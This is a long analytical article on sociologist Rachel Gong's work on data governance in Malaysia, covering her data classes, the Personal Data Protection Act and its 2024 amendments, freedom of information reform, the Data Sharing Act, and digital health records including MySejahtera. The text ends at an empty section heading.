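# Rachel Gong on data governance and personal data protection in Malaysia

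## Who Rachel Gong is and how she classifies data

Rachel Gong is a sociologist who studies how digital technologies affect society. Since 2019 she has written about who may collect, hold, share and reuse data about people in Malaysia. She is an Associate Director of Research at the Khazanah Research Institute (KRI) in Kuala Lumpur, where she set up the research on digital technologies and leads the research team. Her KRI profile, *Dr Rachel Gong*, lists a first degree from Princeton, a doctorate in sociology from Stanford, and current work on digital identity, digital payments and data exchange.

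KRI is a public policy think tank affiliated with Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund, Khazanah Nasional. It dates from February 2014, according to Khazanah Nasional's page *Khazanah Research Institute*. Most of Gong's writing on data consists of short articles in KRI's "Views" series. Such commentaries "do not represent KRI's official views", according to the institute's *Digital Infrastructure & Access* page.

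Gong did much of this work with others. She wrote *Personal Data Privacy and Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) with Hui San Chiam, then edited *#NetworkedNation* (2021), KRI's first book on digital policy. Gong, Kamaruzuki and colleagues divided its eight chapters among themselves. Gong, Shenyi Chua and Chiam wrote the one on personal data, and Ashraf Shaharudin alone wrote the one on open government data. Gong alone wrote the two articles that matter most for data law, *Different Policy Priorities for Different Data Types* (2022) and *Enhancing Data Governance in Malaysia* (2024). She wrote the report *Digital Health Records in Malaysia* (2024) with Ilyana Mukhriz and Jun-E Tan. *AI Governance in Malaysia* (2025) has Tan as first author and Gong as one of three co-authors.

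### From one privacy problem to several

The 2022 article is based on the idea that "data" is too broad a term to legislate about, and that different kinds of data need different rules. Gong reached this idea in stages.

In 2019 she and Chiam were mainly concerned with digital platforms. Their central concept was "behavioural surplus", a term from Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. It means the by-product data that people generate while doing something else online. Gong and Chiam explain it with a search for flights from Kuala Lumpur to Bali. The words typed are the primary data. The surplus is everything else the search engine can record about the search, such as the time of day and of year, the device, and how often the person repeats it. An analyst can use the primary data to find out which destinations are popular, and the surplus to learn a good deal about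 the travellers. Users mostly do not know how much surplus they produce, and in Zuboff's account platforms use it to predict and modify behaviour as well as to improve their services. Gong and Chiam complained that Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act 2010 (PDPA), which covers personal data in commercial transactions, did not limit the types of data a company could collect. They did not yet have a scheme of their own, and asked for more research on where the limits should lie.

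Gong had the outline of a scheme for classifying data by April 2021, when she spoke at a webinar held by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. According to the summary in RSIS's *Surveillance and Privacy during COVID-19 and the Next Normal* (2021), she said that each type of data needs its own policy priorities and that regulation should cover the technical and procedural sides of every stage of data use. She published both points ten months later. In 2019 she and Chiam had written mostly about Google, Facebook and Uber, but at the webinar she discussed MySejahtera, Malaysia's Covid-19 app.

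### Four classes and their priorities

In the 2022 article, Gong first divides data by source of funding. She counts data as public if public funds paid to collect, store and analyse them, and as private if private funds did. In a public-private partnership, the partners' agreement determines who owns which data. Both public and private data include administrative, operational and transactional data, and both can be used to produce research data, meaning statistics and analyses derived from other data.

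Gong adds two further classes, which can fall on either side of that division. She follows the PDPA in defining personal data as information that relates, directly or indirectly, to someone whom it identifies or could identify, such as an address or a bank account number. She again draws on Zuboff for behavioural surplus, which she compares to body language. In her example of a search for a restaurant's address, the search term is transactional data, while the time, the device and the searcher's location are surplus.

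Gong then sets a priority for each class. Public data should be open by default, because the public has paid for them and should be able to use them for research and analysis. Private data may "justifiably be deemed proprietary", so a firm should be free to use its marketing data to improve its products. But Gong argues that it should not be free to share its customers' personal data, because doing so threatens individuals' privacy and risks creating data monopolies.

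The first reason is straightforward, but the second is less convincing. A ban on sharing stops large firms from pooling their records, but it also lets the largest collector keep its data to itself, which does little to weaken a monopoly. Her priority for behavioural surplus addresses hoarding more directly. Private companies hold most of this surplus, and governments have largely left it unregulated, so she wants policymakers to limit how much of it a company may collect, how long the company may keep it, and whom the company may share it with.

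On personal data, Gong is concerned about the state. The PDPA does not apply to the government, and she says this exemption "warrants a review".

A single law is therefore not enough. Gong cites the European Union, which passed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as an umbrella law in 2016 and later wrote laws for particular types of data. She notes that Malaysia had no comprehensive data strategy in early 2022, despite its ambition to lead the region's digital economy.

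### The value chain and five things to govern

Legislators can use the classes to decide which data a rule should cover. Gong uses the data value chain to specify when the rule should apply. The chain consists of the stages data pass through: generation, collection, storage, access, use and deletion. It can loop, because using data often generates new data. For example, a company that analyses a million searches creates a new dataset, which someone must also store, protect and eventually delete.

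Her priorities apply at different points in the chain. Openness for public data and the restriction on sharing customers' records both govern access. The limits on behavioural surplus apply earlier, at collection, and again at deletion. This is probably the most useful thing about the scheme, because a law that regulates only sharing comes too late to stop a company from gathering data it had no good reason to collect.

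Gong then names at least five aspects of governance, two technical and three procedural.

The technical ones are security and interoperability. Data need protection while they move, as when a shop encrypts a customer's payment details, and while stored in a database. Gong adds that the weak point is usually a human user rather than the system itself. Interoperability is the ability of separate systems to exchange and use each other's records. She describes it as data sharing by design, intended to create a commons from which people can combine data for different purposes.

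Mission creep, the first procedural aspect, is the use of data beyond the purpose for which they were collected. Gong sees benefits in it, such as personalised shopping recommendations and possible gains in efficiency, but she also warns that it can break trust and discriminate. For example, if an agency uses an algorithm to pick scholarship students by their standardised test scores, anyone who never sat the test is left out, a result Gong calls data invisibility. Her support for interoperability conflicts somewhat with this concern, because the easier it is to combine two databases, the easier it is to use either for a purpose that nobody mentioned when collecting the data.

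Data sovereignty is the idea that data should fall under the laws and customs of the country where it is stored. This is awkward for governments that rent cloud storage abroad, because their citizens' records may then come under foreign rules, or under none. Gong asks whether citizen data should leave the country at all, and what to do about emails and backups on commercial servers. She describes two responses without choosing between them. China and India regulate foreign apps heavily, while the EU and the United Kingdom remain committed to letting data cross borders as part of digital trade.

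The last aspect, data ownership, is the one on which she has the most questions and the fewest answers.

### A search for school uniforms

Gong gives an example from town planning. Planners have long used the census to count the children in an area and work out how many schools and playgrounds it needs. Technology companies have found they can reach similar conclusions from searches for places to buy school uniforms or supplies. The searches can also show how much parents are thinking of spending, and therefore where families might need more public help.

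The following breakdown applies Gong's classes and priorities to the example of a parent who looks up school uniforms on a phone. Gong does not sort the example item by item herself.

| Item | Class | Rule under Gong's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the search | Private, transactional | The firm may use them to improve its own service |
| Time, device and location | Private, behavioural surplus | Limits on how much the firm collects and how long it keeps it |
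| An account name, or anything else that points to the parent | Private, personal | Restrictions on sharing |
| The census count of children in the district | Public | Open by default |

The planner needs the first two rows together, because without the location the words show only that someone somewhere wants a uniform. Gong classes the useful data in this example as behavioural surplus, although by the reasoning in her restaurant search example the words are transactional. The slip matters a little because behavioural surplus is the class she most wants to restrict.

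A larger difficulty is that her strictest rule applies to the same data whose public value she has just demonstrated. If the search engine may not record the location, the school planner learns nothing about the district. The planner's use is also mission creep by her own definition, since the parent typed those words to find a shop. A later article, *Digital Governance* (2023), which Gong and Jun-E Tan wrote for a United Nations consultation, sharpens the conflict. It endorses purpose limitation, the principle that people should use data only for its original purpose. Read strictly, that principle rules out the planner's use.

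Anonymous totals offer one solution. In both 2019 and 2022, Gong approved of using anonymised personal data for policy, giving the example of location data that show where traffic flow and public transport need improvement. A search company could likewise count searches for uniforms by district, delete the individual records as soon as they were counted, and hand over the totals. Gong shows that privately held data can serve the public, but her article proposes no duty on private firms to give such counts to a ministry, and no price or procedure for getting them.

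Search data also have the problem of data invisibility that Gong describes. Families who do not shop online leave no searches, and they may well be the ones most in need of a new school or a grant for uniforms. Gong discusses inclusion in *Digital Rights as Part of Malaysia's Digital Transformation* (2023), which another think tank, ISIS Malaysia (2022), had published in a collection on digital rights the month before KRI posted it. She defines digital rights as human rights in the internet era, including privacy, education and the right to receive and impart information, and says policy can protect these rights by bringing everyone into digital life on fair terms. She proposes four principles: design that excludes nobody, attention to users' actual experience, good governance (which covers data security and personal privacy), and priority for the public interest over private firms.

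That article is only partly about data, but two of its recommendations also apply to data. Gong wants services to keep non-digital alternatives for people with little access or skill, and the same reasoning suggests keeping the census even when search data are cheaper and faster. She also wants officials to treat persons with disabilities, migrants and marginalised minorities as partners in designing and testing public systems. These partners could point out who is missing from a dataset before a planner relies on it.

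### Where the classes overlap

A single record can belong to several of these classes at once. A patient's file in a government hospital is public data, because taxpayers funded it, and personal data, because it identifies the patient. It should therefore be open by default, but it also needs protection, and Gong does not say which class takes precedence. She can hardly mean that hospitals should publish their patients' files, so the sensible reading is that protection comes first and that openness applies to statistics that cannot be used to identify individuals. A statute would have to make this rule explicit.

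Behavioural surplus and personal data overlap even more. Gong's KRI colleague Chua Shenyi pointed out in *Privacy and Cybersecurity* (2020) that the GDPR counts location data and internet protocol addresses as personal data. The words "directly or indirectly" in the Malaysian definition suggest that it covers them too. By 2023 Gong and Tan were describing surplus as an often unregulated type of personal data, alongside the census, tax and health data that states collect. They proposed that companies gather only what a clearly stated purpose requires, tell users everything they collect, and delete it within a period fixed in advance, though they did not say how long that period should be.

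The best argument for giving surplus its own class, even if it is mostly personal data, goes back to 2019. People know that they are giving a bank their address, but they generally do not know that a search engine is recording how often they repeat a query. Asking for their consent to share such data therefore protects them very little. The separate label identifies the data for which limits at the point of collection matter most.

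By 2024 Gong was classifying data differently. In *Enhancing Data Governance in Malaysia* she distinguishes publicly funded data, intellectual property from private research, consumer data for marketing, and health records, and she recommends separate rules for sectors that need extra protection. Her categories now reflect what the data are about and how people use them, as well as who funded them. This works better for the hospital file, because a health record could come under health rules whether a public or a private clinic created it. Parliament could also amend those rules later without changing the general law.

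Gong does not say in either version who owns data. In 2022 she listed the possible owners: the individual who is the source, the platform that collects the data, the company that stores it, or whoever turns it into something of value. She asked whether MySejahtera's data belongs to the user, the company that made the app or the Ministry of Health, but did not answer. She also left open whether individuals should have the right to trade their data, though she worries about inequality. People with money can already pay to avoid tracking, and people without it may have to give up their privacy to get online, which would create a new kind of digital divide.

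Her later statements suggest that she leans against a market in personal data, though she never says so directly. In *#NetworkedNation* (2022), slides for the government's Economic Planning Unit, she wrote that data governance "cannot be left to individuals and the private sector". A few months later, she and Tan objected to placing the burden of protection on individuals in the name of informed consent, and a seller of personal data would carry that same burden. The data being sold may also concern other people. The Khazanah Research Institute's *Data Relationality* reports that legal scholars regard data as social or relational, which makes it hard to treat privacy as one person's affair. For example, the parent's uniform search also discloses something about a child.

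Most of Gong's rules don't depend on who owns the data, because limits on collecting, keeping or sharing a record apply to whoever holds it. The exception is open public data, where her argument rests on a kind of ownership: the public should have access because it paid for the data.

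## Personal data held by government, and the three laws she asked for

Much of the data that taxpayers have funded is about the public, such as tax returns, school records and applications for aid. The PDPA does not cover these records while the government holds them. In May 2024 Gong discussed three laws that could change how the state handles data: an extended PDPA, a freedom of information act and the planned Omnibus Act. Parliament amended the PDPA two months later and has since passed a law on data sharing between agencies. A freedom of information bill followed in July 2026. Gong wrote her article before all three measures, so she was not assessing any of them.

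### How the PDPA works

Parliament enacted the PDPA, which covers only commercial transactions, in June 2010, and it took effect in November 2013. A company that decides how to process personal data is a "data controller", and a contractor that handles data on a controller's behalf is a "data processor". Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Christopher & Lee Ong, sets out seven principles that controllers must follow:

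- General (section 6): the controller needs the person's consent, unless an exemption applies, and a lawful purpose directly related to its activities. The data must be adequate, relevant and "not excessive" for that purpose.
- Notice and choice (section 7): the controller must issue a written privacy notice in Malay and English.
- Disclosure (section 8): without consent, the controller may disclose data only for the purposes and to the parties in its notice, or under an exemption.
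- Security (section 9): the controller must take practical steps against loss, misuse and unauthorised access.
- Retention (section 10): the controller must destroy data that it no longer needs for the original purpose.
- Data integrity (section 11): the controller must take reasonable steps to keep data accurate and up to date.
- Access (section 12): people may see and correct their data.

Section 3(1) of the Personal Data Protection Act 2010 exempts the federal and state governments from all seven of the Act's data protection principles. For example, a private college must let a student correct a wrong address, but a ministry has no such duty under the Act.

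The exemption leaves open how much data the state may demand from companies the Act covers. The Inland Revenue Board, which collects Malaysia's taxes, once told the casino operator Genting to hand over the personal data of every member of its loyalty programme to enlarge the tax base. Genting refused, arguing that complying would breach its duties to customers under the PDPA. The High Court agreed that the Act did not allow such blanket demands. According to Chambers, the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling because Genting had applied too late, and the Federal Court refused to hear a further appeal. Other judges may still draw on the High Court's reasoning, but they do not have to follow it.

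### The complaint of 2019

Gong and Chiam wrote in 2019 that the PDPA was "rarely enforced" and did not limit what data companies collected or regulate how they used it. They contrasted it with the GDPR, which limits collection to what is necessary and stops companies from saving data for possible future use.

The part about collection and use misdescribes the statute. The general principle already barred excessive collection and required a lawful purpose for processing, and the retention principle already required deletion. The 2024 amendments did not change the substance of either principle.

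The complaint would be stronger if it said that the Act's limits are weak rather than absent. Whether data are excessive under the Act depends on a purpose that the company itself chooses, so a company that describes its purpose broadly can justify collecting a great deal. The Act also sets no fixed retention period. Fixing these weaknesses calls for narrower purposes and fixed retention periods rather than a new principle.

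The complaint about enforcement is much better supported. According to Chambers, only 33 controllers had to pay a compound (a sum that settles an offence without a trial) from 2017 to 2025, and eight cases went to court. The whole private sector therefore averaged fewer than four compounds a year. The largest publicly reported compound was RM108,000. Rajah & Tann Asia's *The Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Bill 2024* (2024) adds that a security services firm had to pay it for breaching three of the principles.

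Individuals cannot sue over a breach of the PDPA when the regulator does not act. Residents of Bangsar Park in Kuala Lumpur tried to sue, alleging that their residents' association had misused their data for a guarded neighbourhood scheme. The Court of Appeal held that a breach of the Act gives no ground for a civil suit, and that complaints must go to the Personal Data Protection Commissioner.

### Extending the PDPA to government

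In 2022 Gong said only that the government's exemption from the PDPA deserved a review. In 2024 she argued that the PDPA should apply to the public sector as well as the private, because the state collects and stores so much personal data, including health and financial data. If Parliament would not extend the PDPA, she said, it should protect state-held data through other laws, "clearly spelled out to the public". Her model for the second option was Singapore, where a separate statute regulates how officials may share data.

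Her model for the first route was the Philippines, whose privacy law covers government. She also wrote that Singapore and the Philippines had amended their privacy laws while Malaysia had not. Her references include Singapore's 2020 amending act, but for the Philippines they list only the original 2012 act and a law firm's guide, so nothing she cites supports her statement about the Philippines. Her case for covering government does not depend on that statement.

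Both houses of Parliament passed the amendments in July 2024. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Dates of Coming into Operation of the Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act* (2024) lists the three stages in which they took effect. The first, on 1 January 2025, was administrative, and the main changes came in April and June.

| Subject | Change | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for breaching a principle | Maximum fine rises from RM300,000 to RM1 million, and maximum prison term from two years to three | 1 April 2025 |
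| Data processors | Processors must meet the security principle themselves and face the same penalties | 1 April 2025 |
| Biometric data | Fingerprints, face scans and similar data become "sensitive", which generally means explicit consent | 1 April 2025 |
| Transfers abroad | Controllers judge for themselves whether the destination's law is similar or gives equivalent protection; the ministerial whitelist, which never named a country, ends | 1 April 2025 |
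| Data protection officers | Controllers and processors must appoint one if they handle data on a large scale | 1 June 2025 |
| Breach notification | Controllers must report serious breaches, or face a fine of up to RM250,000 and two years in prison | 1 June 2025 |
| Portability | People may ask a controller to send their data to another controller, where this is technically feasible | 1 June 2025 |

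The regulator's guidelines require an organisation to have a data protection officer if it processes the data of more than 20,000 people, or the sensitive or financial data of more than 10,000, or if its work involves regular monitoring, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Malaysia Charts Its Digital Course*. A controller must tell the Commissioner of a breach within 72 hours if it affects more than 1,000 people or is likely to cause significant harm. If significant harm is likely, it must also tell the people affected within a further seven days.

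Some of the new duties are weak because, as Rajah & Tann Asia point out, the amendments set no penalty for failing to appoint an officer or for refusing a portability request. The fines are also flat sums, whereas Singapore can fine a large company up to a tenth of its local turnover. A fine of a million ringgit that would seriously threaten a small firm would be a minor cost to a large bank. The duty to report breaches is still a real improvement, because before June 2025 a company could lawfully keep a leak secret.

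None of this applies to government, because Parliament left section 3(1) in place. In The Malaysian Insight's *Govt still exempt from data protection law* (2024), a reader, Hafiz Hassan, called this a "huge disappointment". Hassan noted that the EU and the United Kingdom apply their data protection laws to public authorities and that Singapore at least has a separate framework for them, whereas Malaysia had done neither.

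Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo had already answered this objection in the debate on the bill. He said the Act did not bind PADU, the government's central database of household social and economic data, because the Act is "structured to regulate commercial transactions". He added that governments were still liable for how they handle data, since the Official Secrets Act 1972 and various circulars bind public servants (Media Selangor, *Padu unbound by Personal Data Protection Act*, 2024).

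The first half of this answer describes the exemption without defending it, since Parliament did not have to build the Act around commerce. The second half is stronger, because an official who leaks a file may face prosecution. But secrecy law only covers disclosure. It does not stop an agency from collecting too much data or keeping it too long, and it gives people no right to correct mistakes in their own records.

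A stronger regulator would not close this gap by itself. The Commissioner's office is a government department, and Gobind has proposed turning it into an independent commission. According to The Star's *Govt examining two acts to establish national data commission, says Gobind* (2026), the government was examining two Acts for this purpose in August 2026, and the commission would enforce rules on personal data, AI and other sensitive information. Independence would matter most when the regulator had to investigate a ministry, but the PDPA would not allow such an investigation unless Parliament also changed section 3(1).

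### Freedom of information and official secrets

A freedom of information act gives people the right to request records from their government. Gong gives two reasons for having one. The familiar reason is accountability. In 2000, a Thai journalist used Thailand's act to uncover large-scale government corruption, and Gong suggests that later proposals to restrict the act may have been meant to curtail such use. The other reason is research, which matters more as public records become digital. For example, climate researchers with access to weather data could identify places prone to floods or heat waves.

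The obstacle is the Official Secrets Act, which Gong explains lets each agency decide for itself what counts as restricted, confidential or secret. A right to request documents is of little use if the agency can classify them as secret when it receives the request. In 2023 the law minister, Azalina Othman Said, accepted that a freedom of information act would have to be accompanied by amendments to the secrecy law.

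In Selangor, for example, a residents' group in Petaling Jaya asked for documents on the privatisation of parking fees. The state government first refused, saying they were official secrets, but then had to release most of them. According to Mahavera (2026), in *Getting the Freedom of Information law Malaysia deserves*, several key documents were missing, and the group said it could not properly judge the deal without them.

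The federal bill had its first reading on 13 July 2026. The lower house then sent it to a 12-member select committee, chaired by Azalina, with three months to report and the option of an extension. Astro Awani's *JKPK diberi tiga bulan teliti RUU Kebebasan Maklumat, RUU Admiralti 2026* (2026) reported the deadline on 4 August, so the committee's first term would end around early November. The bill had not become law by mid-October.

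Many groups have criticised the Freedom of Information Bill, mostly on similar grounds. The Malaysian Bar said that it fell far short of international standards and dwelt too much on procedure, in a statement that the reform group Aliran carried as *Freedom of Information Bill* (2026). The Centre for Law and Democracy also found that it failed to meet international standards, and The Star's *NGO raises concerns after findings show Malaysia's FOI Bill among lowest ranked* (2026) put it near the bottom worldwide. Civil society groups asked the government to withdraw it, warning that it preserved secrecy and could criminalise applicants, according to SoyaCincau's *CSOs call Freedom of Information Bill 'incompetent'* (2026). In a statement that Aliran carried in October as *FoI Bill* (2026), three campaign groups welcomed a request by UN human rights experts for clarification from the government.

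Azalina has partly conceded the point, saying at a town hall in Parliament on 28 September that the bill must not turn into a "Control of Information Bill". Alhadjri (2026), in *No point in FOI law if it becomes 'Control of Information Bill'*, reported that participants were still raising the existing secrecy laws as a problem. This suggests that the reform Azalina had called a precondition in 2023 had not yet happened.

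Gong's requests also affect each other, which her article does not discuss. If Gobind is right that the Official Secrets Act helps protect the personal data in PADU, loosening the act would remove some of that protection. Parliament could avoid this by extending the PDPA first, or by writing a firm exception for personal data into the freedom of information act. Gong mentions national security as a ground for refusing an information request, but not the privacy of the people a record describes.

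### From the Omnibus Act to the Data Sharing Act

The Economy Ministry wanted to unify data sources across government to make better policy. Gong thought the idea was sound in principle but would be complicated to carry out. Agencies had incompatible databases and storage standards, each had its own circulars on data, and putting personal data together in cloud storage could make a breach more damaging. The Omnibus Act, which the government proposed in 2023, was supposed to resolve as many of these problems as possible. It was also supposed to support PADU, which combines records from many departments into profiles of individuals and households, as the default government database. Gong hoped the Act would align the agencies' rules, make government data open by default, and enforce good practice in cybersecurity and privacy, but she cautioned that nobody yet knew what it would contain.

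Parliament passed the Data Sharing Act 2025 on this subject. It covers sharing between agencies, the central purpose of the Omnibus plan, but leaves out much of the rest. DFDL's *Malaysia*, a law firm's summary, says the Act came into force on 28 April 2025. Chambers, updated in March 2026, treats the Act as applying in one passage and as not yet in force in another. DFDL is more persuasive because it gives an exact date.

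The Act covers federal bodies, including the general public service, the police, the armed forces and statutory authorities with powers under federal law. Neither it nor the PDPA covers state governments. An agency may ask another for data to make policies or services more efficient, to reduce threats to life, health or safety, to respond to an emergency, or to serve the public interest. The agency that holds the data has 14 days to answer. It must consider whether the purpose warrants sharing, whether sharing would be against the public interest, and whether the other agency can keep the data secure. It may refuse on many grounds, including national security, legal privilege and an ongoing investigation.

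A National Data Sharing Committee sets policy and answers to the Cabinet. The digital ministry's top civil servant chairs it, and its members come from every ministry, the Prime Minister's Department, the security agencies and the Personal Data Protection Department. The committee can add purposes for sharing and grounds for refusal, so officials can widen or narrow the scheme considerably without going back to Parliament.

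Agencies must secure shared data, keep records of what they share, and report unauthorised sharing to the Director General of the National Digital Department. Officials may use the data only for the purpose they received it for, and they have a general duty to keep secret what they learn at work. An outside contractor who breaks the rules while migrating, integrating or analysing the data faces a fine of up to RM1 million, five years in prison, or both.

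These safeguards deal with mission creep only after agencies have shared the data. A family may report its income to one agency to get a school grant, and another agency may then request the figure to make its own programme more efficient. The Act permits that change of purpose but does not allow a further change. It also governs only one stage of the data value chain. It does not require agencies to justify what data they collect or how long they keep them, so it provides only part of the separate protection that Gong proposed as an alternative to extending the PDPA. Agencies may use data that are already freely available without making a request, but the Act does not open government data to the public by default.

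### Keeping the rules up to date

Because technology changes faster than legislation, Gong ended her article with three recommendations for lawmaking in general. One was to regulate sectors such as health separately. Malaysia already does this in banking, where the Financial Services Act 2013 imposes a duty of secrecy with far higher penalties than the PDPA's. The government is taking a similar approach to AI with a bill that is expected in early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

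She also wanted policymakers to consult public interest technologists more often. She uses the term broadly to include civic technologists, citizen scientists and digital rights activists, as well as researchers and lobbyists in universities and industry. The regulator held public consultations on the guidelines for the amended PDPA, but the National Data Sharing Committee has only officials as members. Giving outsiders a seat or two would have been an easy way to follow her advice. She doesn't propose any such mechanism in her article, so policymakers can easily agree with the recommendation without acting on it. Her broad definition is also a problem, because industry lobbyists and digital rights activists will often want opposite things.

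Finally, she asked for more technical expertise among policymakers and their staff in areas such as cross-border data flows and management by algorithm. One example of the need is the new rule on transfers abroad, which requires each company to assess foreign privacy laws for itself. Rajah & Tann Asia expects this to lead to higher costs and inconsistent answers. The Future of Privacy Forum worries that the criteria are so general that almost any country with a privacy statute would meet them. A regulator with enough specialists could assess each country once and publish the result.

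### One income figure in three places

Suppose that a household earns RM4,800 a month, and that its bank, PADU and a federal ministry all come to hold that figure.

The PDPA and the secrecy rule in the Financial Services Act both apply to the bank. If the figure leaks with names and account details, significant harm is likely, so the bank must tell the Commissioner, the central bank and the customer. The customer can complain in writing to the Commissioner, who may investigate and order the bank to fix the fault. A bank that ignores the order commits an offence punishable by a fine of up to RM200,000 and up to two years in prison. The customer cannot claim compensation under the PDPA but may be able to sue for breach of contract.

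The PDPA does not apply when PADU holds the same figure. The Official Secrets Act and the circulars bind the officials who handle it, and an official who leaks it may be punished. As Gobind described them, neither gives the household a right to be told about the leak or a body to complain to. Malaysian courts have occasionally read a right to privacy into the constitution's guarantee of life and personal liberty, according to Chambers, but a lawsuit on that basis would be long and uncertain.

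Suppose a ministry requests the figure from the agency that runs PADU, to check who qualifies for cash aid. The Data Sharing Act governs the transfer. The ministry may use the figure only to assess aid, and if it leaks, the agencies must report this to the Director General. If the bank leaked the figure, it would have to tell the household within about ten days, but neither DFDL nor Chambers mentions any such duty for the agencies, or any compensation for the household. The household can go to the police, since officers ranked sergeant or above may investigate offences under the Act, but it would first have to find out about the leak.

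## Health records as a case of sharing sensitive data

Patients in Malaysia move between clinics and hospitals more easily than their records do. A woman with diabetes may visit a government clinic, have surgery in a public hospital and see a private eye specialist, and each provider may start a new file on her. The government's 1997 Telemedicine Blueprint set the goal of giving each patient one lifetime record that staff and patients could open at any facility. *Putting Patients First*, a December 2023 discussion paper by Mukhriz and Gong, reports that as of 2020 the Ministry of Health had digitalised only 25% of 146 public hospitals and 9% of 1,090 public clinics.

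Public hospitals handled 73.0% of admissions in 2022 and 84.3% of hospital outpatient care, as Gong notes in *Prescribing Digital Integration to the Health Industry* (2024). Private hospitals handled the rest, and Gong thinks their share may grow because the public system is short of doctors and some of its facilities need upgrades. A shared record that covered only public facilities would therefore miss much of the care that many patients receive.

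### Why earlier systems did not connect

Gong, Ilyana Mukhriz and Su Lin Lim looked for the causes inside hospitals. Their paper, Khazanah Research Institute's *Case Studies of Hospital Digitalisation* (2023), examines three systems that hospitals acquired in different ways. The ministry bought the Total Hospital Information System ready-made from vendors. Outside vendors built Sistem Pengurusan Pesakit to the ministry's specifications, and a teaching hospital developed i-Pesakit in-house. All three had similar problems with procurement, infrastructure, design, staff adoption, interoperability and data governance.

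Three cases cannot show how common each problem is, but they are evidence against the idea that the ministry simply chose the wrong way to buy software. Most of the paper's seven recommendations are practical ones, such as better internet connections, proper training, and consulting users both before and after a system is installed.

MyHix, an earlier platform for sharing records between hospitals, ran mostly in a few large public hospitals across Peninsular Malaysia, and few people used it, according to The Star's *Diagnosing what ails digital medical records*.

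*Putting Patients First* compares Malaysia with Australia, China, Singapore and the United States, whose health services and record systems vary widely. Mukhriz and Gong argue that patients who control their own health data can manage their health better, which matters more as the population ages. Such a comparison is a good source of designs to copy, but much weaker evidence that any one design made patients healthier, because the countries differ in so many other ways.

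In May 2024 Gong, Mukhriz and Jun-E Tan brought this research together in *Digital Health Records in Malaysia*, which covers three decades of digitalisation. Gong and colleagues make four recommendations:

- update health data law, because current provisions may not fully cover how organisations collect, use and disclose health information;
- invest more in basic digitalisation, counting the cost of a system over its whole life and the state of the buildings and networks it needs;
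- raise public awareness of why patients should have access to their records, as part of a shift from "medical paternalism to patient autonomy";
- enforce consistent data standards across public and private care, and update them regularly.

The case for a new law was that patients had no formal way to approve a transfer of their data or to decide how others used it, and that neither the ministry nor healthcare providers had to tell them about a leak. The 2024 amendments have since introduced breach notification for private hospitals, but the ministry still has no duty to tell patients about a leak.

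### Three measures and three portals

Gong's September 2024 article focuses these recommendations on joining public and private records. Her first recommendation is to enroll more patients. Small and rural facilities need better hardware and networks, and the public needs enough digital and health literacy to understand the purpose of a digital record and use it.

Her second measure is to enforce shared standards, which Malaysia recommends but does not require. One such standard is a minimum data set, a fixed list of items that every record must contain in an agreed format. Without one, a hospital might store a penicillin allergy as a coded entry while another mentions it in a doctor's free-text note. A computer at a third hospital can pick up the coded entry automatically but may miss the note, even if the databases are connected.

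The third measure is regulation. Gong wants extra protection for health data, and limits on its use that put the health of as many people as possible ahead of profit. Her statement that existing data regulations do not specifically address health data is a little too sweeping. A code of practice requires private hospitals to get additional consent before using patient data for non-medical purposes such as direct marketing, as her colleagues Tan and Mukhriz explained in *Challenges Arising From Digitalising Health Records* (2023). The code also lets hospitals keep anonymised data for research indefinitely. This worries Tan and Mukhriz because researchers elsewhere have warned that companies may be able to trace such data back to individuals.

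Gong's example of a better design is the exchange platform in the state of Negeri Sembilan, the pilot site for the national records programme. It has separate portals for healthcare providers, patients and facility administrators, each with different permissions to see data. An administrator who manages beds, for instance, has no obvious need to read a psychiatrist's notes. Users need only a web browser, so a small clinic can join without buying much equipment, although it needs a reliable connection. The portals' permissions limit what a curious employee can look up, but they do much less to stop an intruder who breaks into the database behind them.

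When Gong wrote, the ministry planned to extend the platform to every public facility but had no clear plan for connecting it to private ones.

### MySejahtera along the data value chain

The Covid-19 app MySejahtera was adopted more widely than any of these hospital systems. According to Gong, in 2021 it had the highest installation rate (85%) and open rate (92%) of any Covid-19 health app in the world. She takes this as evidence that Malaysia can adopt a health app quickly when the government supports it. However, people had stronger reasons to install an app during the pandemic than they will have to install one for ordinary medical records.

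The app collected contact tracing data, which the government stored with medical records in a central public database. In 2022, Gong cited this as a particular reason to review the government's exemption from the PDPA. People later used the app to register for vaccination, show their vaccination records and make health appointments, and the ministry used it for infectious disease surveillance.

Much of this helped patients. They could show proof of vaccination on any make of phone, and Gong credits the vaccination programme with showing that public and private providers could work together smoothly.

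Whether it was also mission creep depends on what people were told. Sinar Daily's *MySejahtera* reported that Khairy Jamaluddin, then health minister, guaranteed that the government would use the data in the MySejahtera app only for the pandemic. By February 2026 the app held nearly 43 million records, according to The Vibes' *MOH to complete electronic medical records rollout in primary care by 2027* (2026). About 30 million were for vaccinations, seven million for prescriptions, three million for dental care and 2.8 million for health screening. The ministry was about to add 90,000 medical images under a policy it calls "One Individual, One Record".

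Dental and prescription records are new data with their own purpose, so adding them expands the app without breaking the promise about the old data. But if the 30 million include Covid vaccination records, the ministry is now using pandemic data for a lifetime health record, which is mission creep by Gong's definition. This is probably benign, since doctors have good reason to know which vaccines a patient has had. Using old contact tracing data for policing or tax would be a far more serious breach of the same promise.

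Deletion, the last stage, also differs for the two kinds of data. A contact trace loses its value within weeks, while a lifetime health record is useful because it is kept, so a single retention period for everything in the app would suit neither.

In February 2022, Gong left open the question of who owns MySejahtera's data, and by early April it was the subject of a political row. A private company, KPISoft Malaysia (later Entomo Malaysia), had developed the app as a corporate social responsibility project. *Malaysians worry over reported plan to sell contact tracing app* (Global Voices, 2022) cites news reports that the government had adopted it without a contract. According to the Malaysian think tank IDEAS, Entomo had agreed to transfer the app's intellectual property and license its software to another private firm, MySJ, for RM337.6 million. The app had more than 38 million users at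 the time.

Khairy answered that the government fully owned the data. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee wanted the government to keep full ownership of the app as well. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt must uphold data protection standard, says think tank* (2023), the committee's chairman said that the company's appointment had not followed government procedure and that no minutes or supporting documents existed. The committee was right to want the government to own both the data and the app, because a ministry that owns the data but not the software may still depend on a private firm to store, secure and transfer the data.

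### What a linked record exposes

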